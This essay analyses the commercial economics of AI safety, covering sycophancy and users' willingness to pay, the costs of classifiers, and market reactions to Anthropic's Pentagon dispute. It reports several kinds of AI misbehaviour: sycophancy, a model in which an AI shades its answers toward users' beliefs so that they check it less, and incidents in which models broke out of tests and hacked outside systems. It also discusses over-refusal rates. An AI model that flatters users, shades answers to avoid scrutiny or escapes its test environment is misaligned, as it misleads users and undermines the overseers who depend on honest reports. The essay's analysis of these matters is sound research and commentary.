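None of these experiments measured how much users would pay for flattery. *PRISM-X* comes closest. Its 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated answers from various models in a study two years earlier. The researchers used that study's ratings to train two versions of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned each person's own tastes. In a blind test, participants then compared both versions with the untuned model and with an untuned model whose instructions described the user.

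Participants preferred the tuned models, which scored half a point higher than the untuned models on a ten-point sycophancy scale even though nobody had trained them to flatter. The tuned models also gave longer, more specific answers and behaved more like friends. Flattery built up during conversations. When the model was more sycophantic, the user tended to be more agreeable in the next message, and the reverse was also true.

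Participants also stated the most they would pay, from $0 to $10, for a weekly subscription to each model. The bidding worked as it did for the privacy label in Erlei and colleagues' experiment, except that the purchase was hypothetical, so participants lost no money if they bid carelessly.

People bid more for the preferred models. On average, they bid 43 cents a week more for the personally tuned model than for the original, 33 cents more for the one that had learned from everyone, and 22 cents less for the one with a description of the user.

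Only part of that premium was for sycophancy. Among answers that were equally long, specific, friendly and opinionated, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale. The tuned models led the other two by roughly 7 points. The half-point increase in sycophancy from tuning would account for about 1.1 of those points, and greater specificity for about 2.2. If bids followed ratings, the extra sycophancy was worth about 8 cents a week, or 35 cents a month.

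The 35-cent estimate is rough because it relies on correlations, hypothetical bids and a small model that was already old. It suggests that people reward sycophancy itself, not just the friendly tone that often comes with it. But 35 cents is under 2% of a $20 subscription, and a provider could probably make up for the lack of this much flattery by giving slightly more specific answers.

### Agreeing with users to avoid a check

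A provider can gain from agreeing with users even if they don't enjoy it. Two economists at Florida State University, Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show how with a mathematical model. (This is Xiaoyu Cheng, while Myra Cheng led the study of personal conflicts.)

A company advertises how well its AI does at, say, mathematics. A user with a legal question doesn't know whether the AI is equally reliable in law. The company wants her to think it is, because she will leave if she becomes convinced that it isn't. She judges the AI by how far its answer is from what she already believed and, if she checks the answer, by what she finds.

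If the user never checks the AI's answers, or checks them at random, the company gains by exaggerating them. A well-informed source has strong evidence, so its answers often differ a lot from what the user believed, while an honest but poorly informed source stays closer to her belief. A weaker AI therefore looks more reliable if its answers depart further from her belief than its evidence justifies. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the AI gives its evidence a weight of 0.3 and the user's belief a weight of 0.7, while an AI as good as advertised would give the evidence a weight of 0.97. If the user never checks, the company's best strategy is to multiply each answer's distance from her belief by √(0.97/0.3), or about 1.8. If she checks a quarter of all answers at random, the best factor is 1.19.

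Most people probably accept an answer that matches what they already thought and check one that surprises them. If a company's AI is weaker than advertised, checks hurt the company on average, because the AI's answers tend to be further from the truth than the advertised standard. The company therefore has a reason to give answers closer to what the user already believes, since those attract fewer checks.

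Suppose a shop owner expects flat sales next year, while the AI's honest estimate is growth of 10%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. She checks 20% of answers that match her expectation, and 4 percentage points more for each point of growth in the answer. If the advertised reliability is close to perfect, the company's loss is roughly proportional to

chance of a check × (5² + (answer − 10)²)

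The part in parentheses is the average squared error that a check reveals.

| Answer | Chance of a check | Average squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 64% | 26 | 16.6 |
| 10% (honest) | 60% | 25 | 15.0 |
| 9% | 56% | 26 | 14.6 |
| 8% | 52% | 29 | 15.1 |

The company does best with 9%, because moving the answer one point toward the owner's belief avoids some checks and adds little error, while moving it two points adds too much error to be worthwhile. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, if the user rarely checks unsurprising answers but checks up to a quarter of surprising ones, the AI shifts about 85% of its answers toward her belief.

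By this account, removing users' ratings from training would not end the incentive to flatter. Checking every answer equally would not end it either, because that leads back to exaggeration. The incentive fades when the AI is nearly as reliable in the user's field as the company advertises. Publishing separate accuracy scores for law, medicine and tax should therefore help, because customers would know what to expect in each.

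Cheng and Reshidi offer no data on real companies, and they assume that users know the company's policy for shading answers, which seems unrealistic. A company also seems unlikely to calculate how much to shade each answer, but training could produce the same result without anyone intending it. If the people who rate answers mostly check the surprising ones, they will catch more errors in those, and the AI will learn that agreeable answers are less likely to be marked wrong.

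### The update that tested well

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, long ChatGPT's main model, is evidence from a real product. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

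OpenAI had added a reward in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the update and seemed to like it. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how people use the model. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the users' response.

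Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. It said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised that concerns about a model's behavior could block future releases even when user tests look good. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

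This test is more realistic than a laboratory experiment because people were using ChatGPT for their own purposes. But OpenAI published no figures, and users may have liked the update for other reasons, since it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Feedback after the full release was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. Users can like a flattering answer and still dislike constant flattery. The withdrawal did no visible damage to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time and kept growing, though many other things affected its growth.

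### The return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Willison (2025) described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint about the launch. The next day, Sam Altman announced that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could keep using it while OpenAI watched how many did (reproduced in Willison, 2025). BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade* quotes Altman admitting that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. Soon all paying customers had GPT-4o in their standard menu, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, but free users did not get it back.

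Some paying customers clearly cared about the model's personality, and their complaints changed OpenAI's plans within a day. The version of GPT-4o they wanted back was not the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. OpenAI later said that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", while others needed more time to move creative work to a new model. Warmth and familiarity are different from flattery, though GPT-4o also flattered users a lot. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI said it wanted GPT-5 to be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

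The episode also doesn't show how much anyone would pay for GPT-4o. Subscribers got it back at the price they were already paying, and OpenAI hasn't published how many people subscribed or kept their subscriptions because of it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users couldn't. If one daily user in 20 had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

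Fortune (2026) estimated the number at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low for a product with more than 800 million weekly users, so the number could be several times higher. But even 400,000 people paying $20 a month would bring in $96 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

These users could be intensely loyal. One wrote on X that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o made them feel it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who didn't know which model they were talking to, were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again after talking to the newer GPT-5.2 than after talking to GPT-4o. A four-minute chat about a tax bill can't reproduce an attachment formed over months, so this result is better evidence about new customers than about the ones who protested.

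## Whether customers notice safety and act on it

A provider benefits commercially from being safer only if buyers find out that it is safer and enough of them respond by switching to it, staying with it or paying more. Users who liked GPT-4o complained within a day of its removal because they could see it was gone, but few customers would notice if a provider quietly weakened its safeguards.

In Spence's condition, w is the amount that marginal customers will pay for one more step of safety, and it falls when customers don't notice safety or don't act on it. Suppose marginal customers would pay 10 cents a unit for a safeguard if they knew about it, but only one in five knows. The safeguard then attracts a fifth as much business, and w falls to 2 cents. If the safeguard costs 4 cents a unit, the provider loses money on it and would need two in five to know about it to break even. Customers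 who know about the safeguard but don't switch providers lower w in the same way.

### What buyers can find out

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. Outsiders publish ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's index, and test results, such as CAISI's on DeepSeek. Auditors also certify some company practices. A SOC 2 report covers how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 42001 covers its procedures for managing AI risks, but neither certifies that a particular model is safe.

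Buyers see little information about safety when they choose an AI product. A system card can run to more than a hundred pages, and app stores show star ratings but no safety grades. No published study appears to have tracked a provider's sales before and after a bad system card or index score. In Zou's survey, most users didn't know whether their assistant was trained on their conversations, which is much easier to look up than how well it resists misuse.

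### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles restaurants were in a similar position until 1998. County inspectors scored their hygiene, but the restaurants didn't have to show customers their scores. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to put letter grades in restaurant windows. An A meant a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B 80 to 89 and a C 70 to 79.

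*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants to measure the effects of hygiene grades. Before the grades were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. Inspectors came at random times and cities adopted the display rule on different dates, so this is good evidence that the grades themselves changed demand.

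It is less certain that the grades made food safer. Hygiene scores rose by 5.3%, but a suspicious number were exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked violations to spare restaurants a B. Jin and Leslie's best evidence of real improvement was a 20% drop in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found nearly the same drop, following a large salmonella outbreak, in Southern California counties that had not introduced grades. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that Los Angeles had improved relative to the rest of California, but conceded that the difference from its southern neighbors was insignificant. They suggested the grades might have influenced restaurants in those counties too. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on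 revenue and scores.

How a grade is presented also matters. When Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12%, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by another 9%. By analogy, a short warning next to a model's price might influence more buyers than another chapter in its system card.

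Grade cards worked less well in cities where restaurants could choose whether to post them. Restaurants with an A gained only 3.3% there, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie think customers took a missing card to mean that the inspector hadn't come yet. Some of the best restaurants also didn't post their grades, which *Incomplete Disclosure* interprets as a way of showing that they didn't need to. AI developers still largely decide which test results to publish, so a buyer can't tell whether a missing result was bad, unimportant or never measured.

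A good brand only partly substitutes for published grades. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain and relying on repeat customers both gave restaurants reasons to keep clean, but that hygiene still improved significantly after grading was introduced. AI providers depend heavily on repeat customers, so reputation may give them a stronger incentive to be safe than it gives a restaurant beside a highway to be clean.

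The comparison fails for external safety. Diners avoid a C because they don't want to get sick, while a grade for resistance to misuse would mainly describe risks to people other than the buyer. Hygiene is also easier to score. Los Angeles inspectors took off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches, but there is no agreed deduction for a model that helps with a cyberattack. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports that Leslie warned about applying the lesson to health insurers, because their customers want different things and the companies might optimize for the grade. Both problems apply to AI, since a novelist may dislike the caution that a hospital wants, and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test.

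### The dispute with the Defense Department

In early 2026 a political fight made Anthropic's position on safety visible to customers, roughly as a hygiene card in the window does for a restaurant. The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. News of the dispute came out in late January, and Anthropic lost its contract with the department on February 27. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within about a day.

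Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on February 28 (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). ChatGPT still had more US downloads until Claude passed it on March 2. But Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on February 28 as the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the app-data company Sensor Tower. Subscription revenue from Claude's app rose by 28% on February 27 and another 25% the next day, or 60% in total. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude the following week (Fortune, 2026).

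ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% that Saturday, but Lee found that they were only 2% below their level a week earlier. Claude's percentages look large partly because it had few users to begin with. Just before the dispute peaked, 6% of American adults had ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

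The table shows three apps' shares of daily US chatbot users over a longer period. The figures come from monthly briefs by Apptopia, another app-data company, including *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Apptopia added Meta AI to its count in the summer, which lowers the other apps' later shares somewhat. A dash means the briefs don't give a number in their text.

| Month | Claude | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
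| December 2025 | 1.3% | – | 12% |
| January 2026 | 1.5% | 45.3% | 15.2% |
| February | about 4% | 42% | 15.3% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% | 13.5% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% | – |
| May | about 17% | – | 10.6% |
| June | – | – | 8.7% |
| July | 16.6% | – | – |
| August | 14.4% | – | – |

Apptopia counted 7.4 million downloads of Claude in March, nearly triple the February figure, but 3.2 million in August. Daily use lasted longer, peaking in June, and Claude's share in August was still 11 times its December level. That is unusual, since about half of casual AI users stop in any given month, according to Apptopia.

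The dispute almost certainly caused the jump at the end of February, because the jump came on the same days as the news. It explains the months of growth before and after less well. Claude had already climbed from 124th place in the US App Store on January 28 to the twenties by February 22, while Anthropic ran its Super Bowl commercials and promoted Cowork, a new tool for office work. Apptopia credits Claude's success mainly to better products and advertising for the app, but it has no data on people's motives, and early reports of the dispute appeared in the same weeks. Claude's gains in April and May, when the dispute was old news, fit Apptopia's explanation better.

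ChatGPT was also losing share long before OpenAI's deal. Its share fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, an average of 2.5 points a month. It then fell 3.3 points in March and only 0.6 in April, so the deal may have added about one point to the loss expected from the earlier trend. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites* reports a similar pattern in uninstalls, which were 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April. ChatGPT also had more users than a year earlier, which may explain part of the increase.

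Many people added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. Apptopia found that 65.8% of Claude's users were also using ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. It also found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days, but in the three other pairings it studied, people spent more time in their old app after trying a new one. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) likewise found little sign that one company's launches took users from another's models.

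Most of Claude's new users probably paid nothing. *Claude subscriptions are rising*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana, draws on card records from about 28 million US consumers. The records show Claude gaining subscribers in record numbers in January and February, most of them on the $20 plan, and OpenAI still adding subscribers rapidly after its deal. By mid-May the number of consumers paying for Claude was about 75% higher than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Daily users of the app had increased 12-fold by then. This comparison is imprecise because the payment and usage data cover different people, and many programmers pay for Claude without using the phone app.

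The Next Web suggests that another clash with the government, in June, also helped Claude. The government had ordered Anthropic to shut down its most powerful models because of a disputed method of bypassing their safeguards. But the card records end in mid-May, so they don't cover this clash, and daily use of Claude fell after June.

Even the February jump is ambiguous evidence of demand for safety. Some people surely admired Anthropic's refusal, which protects others at least as much as Claude's users. Others may have wanted to annoy the Trump administration, or had never heard of Claude before. They all reacted to a public stand that anyone could understand from a headline, and a provider doesn't get that kind of headline for halving its model's rate of dangerous answers.

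### Business customers and the blacklist

Business customers, by contrast, had a reason to leave Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters report in The Standard, summarizes the damage the company's executives described in court filings. One partner had replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, ending an expected pipeline of more than $100 million. A financial technology company had cut a $10 million contract in half, and another customer had paused a $15 million contract. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions had run into trouble. More than 100 business customers had written to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt". Anthropic's chief financial officer said the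 government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Anthropic had an interest in making the damage look severe to the court, which it wanted to block the designation, and in making it look small to customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected, because the designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. That statement and the claims of damage in court can both be true if customers overreacted. A judge temporarily blocked the designation later in March, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast. Any lasting loss was therefore small compared with the growth, though revenue might have been higher without the dispute.

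Consumers could plausibly have made up for part of the loss. Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million a year from current and planned defense contracts. 625,000 people on the $20-a-month plan pay $150 million in a year. At a million sign-ups a day, one week would bring in that many subscribers if one in 11 new users subscribed and stayed for a year. But the $150 million excludes any losses from defense contractors and the nervous banks, and far fewer than one in 11 may have subscribed, judging by the gap between app use and card payments.

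### When safety failed

Customers who care about safety should also react to failures. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026). Between July 30 and October 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests and had taken unintended actions on real websites.

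App usage data show no clear penalty. *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports that most chatbot apps were flat or down in July. The category fell another 3.4% in August, excluding Copilot, which Microsoft was phasing out. That was the third monthly decline in a row, so the decline began before the break-in. Apptopia reports that Claude lost 7.0% of its daily users in August, the first full month after Anthropic's first disclosure. Customers may have been reacting to the news, but Claude's daily use had already peaked in June and its downloads in March.

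Revenue grew by almost half at both companies in the third quarter. If the incidents drove customers away, new business more than made up for the loss. But new models and OpenAI's price cuts arrived in the same quarter. Customers with annual contracts may also be unable to leave until their contracts expire, so fourth-quarter figures would be a better test for them.

Customers who stayed were also not necessarily indifferent. Someone upset by OpenAI's break-in would have learned nine days later that Anthropic had a similar problem, and may have concluded that no leading provider was safer. Punishing whichever company disclosed an incident could even be bad for safety, because it would reward companies for keeping quiet. Restaurant hygiene grades avoid this problem because inspectors find the violations and don't rely on restaurants to report them.

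The scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was easier for consumers to understand. People were using it to make sexualized images of real women without their consent, which caused widespread outrage in January 2026. Yet Grok's share of daily US users rose from 12% in December to a record 15.2% that month (Blacker 2026, in an earlier issue of *Gen AI Chatbots*), and it held steady in February. Its daily users fell by 28.2% between April and June, but that looks too late to be a reaction to the images, and most who left were casual users.

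The app figures leave out people who use Grok inside X, Musk's social network, and Grok might have grown faster without the scandal. Still, the publicity didn't visibly hurt Grok and may have helped it. The women harmed by the images weren't the ones choosing the product, and some users wanted the feature that produced those images. For those users, a safeguard against such images has a negative w in Spence's terms.

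### What business buyers require

Companies can investigate a provider more easily than consumers can. A large buyer can send a security questionnaire, insist on an audit report and write conditions into the contract. But there is little public evidence of what companies ask AI providers for, and most of it comes from individual companies that had some reason to disclose it.

In those accounts, safety nearly always means the buyer's own safety. AT&T wanted accuracy and control of its data, and other American firms worried about surveillance through Chinese models. The customers in Anthropic's court filings had a different worry. The financial technology company that halved its contract said the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit more money to Claude. It didn't claim that Claude had become less accurate or secure. It seems to have worried that using Claude could cause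 trouble with the government, so a stand that protected the public made Anthropic a riskier supplier.

The incidents of summer 2026 could make wider safety matter more in procurement. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* draws lessons from them for security chiefs at British companies. If a bank's AI agent broke into another firm's systems, the bank would have to explain itself to customers and regulators, so it has a selfish reason to ask how often the model oversteps its limits. A model's willingness to help strangers build weapons creates no such problem for the bank, and a data-security certificate wouldn't reveal it.

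### Whether Anthropic's revenue proves that safety sells

Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI, and some observers see its success as proof that customers reward safety. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that the surge in app downloads suggests Anthropic's mission fits its market better than critics had assumed. That is a reasonable reading of one week in March, but consumer apps bring in only a small part of Anthropic's revenue.

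Coding explains much more of it. According to the journalist Barbara Booth, Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, was earning billions of dollars a year by the time of the dispute and was one of the company's fastest-growing products. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, which are highest for customers who run agents all day. The buyers who explained their choices publicly talked about cost and mistakes.

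The timing also suggests that coding contributed more to Claude's growth than safety did. Anthropic has presented itself as the careful AI company since 2021, but in December 2025 Claude still had only 1.3% of daily US app users. A month earlier, Apptopia's analyst had written that Claude's chance of becoming a mass consumer product might be over. Better coding models, new tools and heavy advertising can explain why growth took off in 2026, but a reputation that had barely changed in years can't explain it by itself.

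A more modest claim, that a focus on safety improves the product, is harder to dismiss. Alignment research may be part of what makes Claude good at coding, since programmers can hand more work to an agent that follows instructions and reports failed tests. Anthropic's mission may also attract researchers who would otherwise have improved a competitor's product. In either case, customers pay for what benefits them, and the profits can fund safety work that benefits others, even though customers never asked for it.

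Total revenue can't show how much safety adds, because customers buy the coding ability and the safety together. Better evidence would come from a rival that matched Claude's price, clearly beat it at coding and did worse in independent safety tests. Programmers who knew about those results and stayed with Claude would be giving up better coding for safety, though some would stay just because switching is a nuisance.

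## What safety features cost to provide

Providers spend money on safeguards, safety research and testing. Safety can also reduce sales when a model refuses a harmless request or comes out late, or when the provider won't serve a customer.

### Screening every request

Anthropic has published unusually clear figures for the running cost of one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. These models read conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, even after the researchers switched to a smaller classifier to save money. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the cost of the 2026 successor at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

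The new system is cheaper because a small probe screens conversations and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of a large classifier running on everything. The probe costs almost nothing to run because it reads calculations that Claude has already made while writing its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe sent on about 5.5% of a month's real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

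The table compares the designs they tested. They give each cost relative to the old design, and the third column multiplies this by 23.7%.

| Design | Cost relative to the old design | Implied addition to serving cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150% | 36% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% |
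| Probe, then a classifier (final version) | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

Refusals fell less than Anthropic's summary suggests. In 2025 the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic described that increase as not statistically significant. The company now reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and from that baseline the drop is about a third. The final version also refuses slightly more than the third design in the table, which costs eight times as much to run.

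A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of those requests may have been dangerous. If each wrongful refusal cost Anthropic only the price of the answer, the company would have lost at most $8.5 million of its $17.0 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But a few customers probably get most of the refusals. If biologists and chemists send 1% of all requests and get all the refusals, the classifiers block 5% of their requests, which could easily lead a laboratory to change providers.

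The 1% figure covers only classifiers that screen for help with those four kinds of weapon, not other safeguards. It would be higher for a cheap model. On Haiku 4.5, the second classifier would be as large as the model it guards, so checking 5.5% of traffic could add about 5% to the cost.

### Research, staff and testing

Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a dollar figure, but we can calculate a ceiling. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing, which puts that spending at $9.9 billion. Even if all of it had gone to research, 6% would be about $590 million, or 3.5% of revenue. If half went to research, safety's share would be $300 million,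 or 1.7% of revenue.

This is the company's own estimate for one week, so the share in a typical month could be quite different. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like this one.

It is also unclear how many of Anthropic's employees work on safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company said it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and that more than 100 others would follow in November. If 100 people cost $2 million each per year, the total is $200 million, or 0.3% of annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic may lose more from the work they leave behind, because most of them come from the teams that build its models.

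Developers publish even less about the cost of testing before release. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours trying to get past the final version of the classifiers. At $200 an hour, that time would cost about $350,000. Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than three minutes in the third quarter. The figure leaves out prizes, computing and the researchers' own time, and it covers only one safeguard. A full set of tests for a new model must cost many times more, but it would have to cost $170 million to reach 1% of that quarter's revenue.

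All of these figures depend on what a company counts as safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but he includes informing the public and arguing for regulation in that fraction. Nolan describes alignment as both how well a model follows its user's instructions and how well it keeps to human values, but following instructions is part of any good product.

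Outsiders have tried other measures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looks at companies' published research, though its author warns that this may reveal little about their real priorities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, but they need a supplement to explain which work counts as improving capabilities. Until companies agree on a definition, one of them could double its reported safety budget by relabeling work it already does.

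### The alignment tax

Making a model safer can also make it less capable, and researchers call the loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning. If a model scores J(θ₀) on reasoning tests before safety training and J(θ) afterwards, then

safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

when the score falls, and zero otherwise. A model that drops from 80% to 77% has paid a tax of 3 points.

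*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021. The trade-off between safety and performance is older. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), image classifiers became less accurate when researchers trained them to resist manipulation. The survey also reports that language models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

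Customers may not mind such losses. In 2022 OpenAI used this kind of training to make InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that followed instructions better. InstructGPT did worse on some standard language tests, but people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Safety training can also lower the performance of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that teaching a model to reason made it less safe. Another round of safety training restored its safety but lowered its scores on three reasoning benchmarks. Training the model on plain refusals made it safer than training it on examples with reasoning, but lowered its accuracy more.

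*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to turn alignment up or down, tested on two small open-weight models. When the researchers raised the setting from 0 to 2, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a school math test fell from 57% to 55%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 82% to 66%. They call the loss of reasoning slight, but Qwen's drop was large. Both models' scores on a truthfulness test rose to 61%, from 54% and 56%. A customer who wants reliable facts might prefer the more aligned version, but one who wants help with calculations probably wouldn't.

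Newer methods try to avoid the safety tax. One method listed in *Mitigating Safety Tax* leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model only for results that a program can verify. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. The paper predicts that developers will adopt safety methods more readily when they are easy to add and barely reduce capability.

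So the tax still exists, but its size depends on the training method. Much of this evidence comes from open models that got their safety training at the end. It may not apply to Claude or GPT-6.2, and outsiders can't easily check because Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell versions without safety training.

Even a small loss of capability from safety features could substantially reduce a frontier model's usage. Zhang and colleagues found a 15-fold gap in token share for one standard deviation of capability. If that relationship holds in proportion for small differences, a model that lost a tenth of a standard deviation would lose about 24% of its token share, and it would have to be about a third cheaper to win that back.

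### What customers get for the money

Some safety work also improves the product, such as the alignment research that may help Claude write software. Anthropic would probably do much of this work even if it cared only about profit.

Securing a model's weights benefits the provider as well as the public. With stolen weights, a criminal could use the model without safeguards, and a competitor could sell it without paying for the training. But screening for weapons requests and testing for dangerous abilities are almost entirely a cost to the provider, apart from any lawsuits and bans they prevent.

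Research that seems like pure cost can still save money later. Anthropic's probe came out of its interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Customers didn't ask for that research, but it helped cut the cost of screening from 23.7% of serving costs to about 1%. If serving takes 40% of revenue and the classifiers screened all traffic, the difference would be worth $1.5 billion a quarter to Anthropic, more than twice the ceiling for its spending on safety computing. The real saving is smaller, because Anthropic probably wouldn't have run the old version on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues say that the old version's computing costs and refusals limited where the company could use it.

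### Passing the cost on to customers

If serving costs make up 40% of a model's price and the provider passes on any increase in full, a safeguard that adds 1% to serving costs raises the price by 0.4%. One that adds 25%, slightly more than the classifiers added in 2025, raises it by 10%.

The assumption that serving takes 40% of the price is plausible. According to Tully, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter and took in $11.6 billion, so training and serving together took 48% of revenue. If serving took 57% of the price, the direct cost share in OpenAI's 2025 accounts, the two price increases would be 0.6% and 14%.

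The table uses elasticities of 1.1 and 1.9 in absolute value, from the estimates for hosts of open-weight models and for the GPT-5.6 Terra discount. It assumes that customers place no value on the safeguard and that rivals don't change their prices. Because the provider's margin per token stays the same, its gross profit falls by the same percentage as the number of tokens it sells. The last row applies this to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, with 60% left after serving costs.

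| | Safeguard adds 1% to serving cost | Safeguard adds 25% to serving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price increase | 0.4% | 10% |
| Fall in tokens sold at an elasticity of 1.1 | 0.4% | 10% |
| Fall in tokens sold at an elasticity of 1.9 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Fall in quarterly gross profit | $45–77 million | $1.0–1.7 billion |

The smaller increase hardly matters next to existing price gaps. Suppose a rival charges 40 cents for what Claude Opus 5.5 sells for $4. Adding the cost of the new classifiers would raise Claude's price to about $4.02, or from 10 to 10.04 times the rival's price. The old classifiers would raise it to $4.40, or 11 times the rival's price. Someone who already pays ten times as much for Claude won't leave over another 0.4%, and removing the safeguard wouldn't bring back anyone who left to save 90%.

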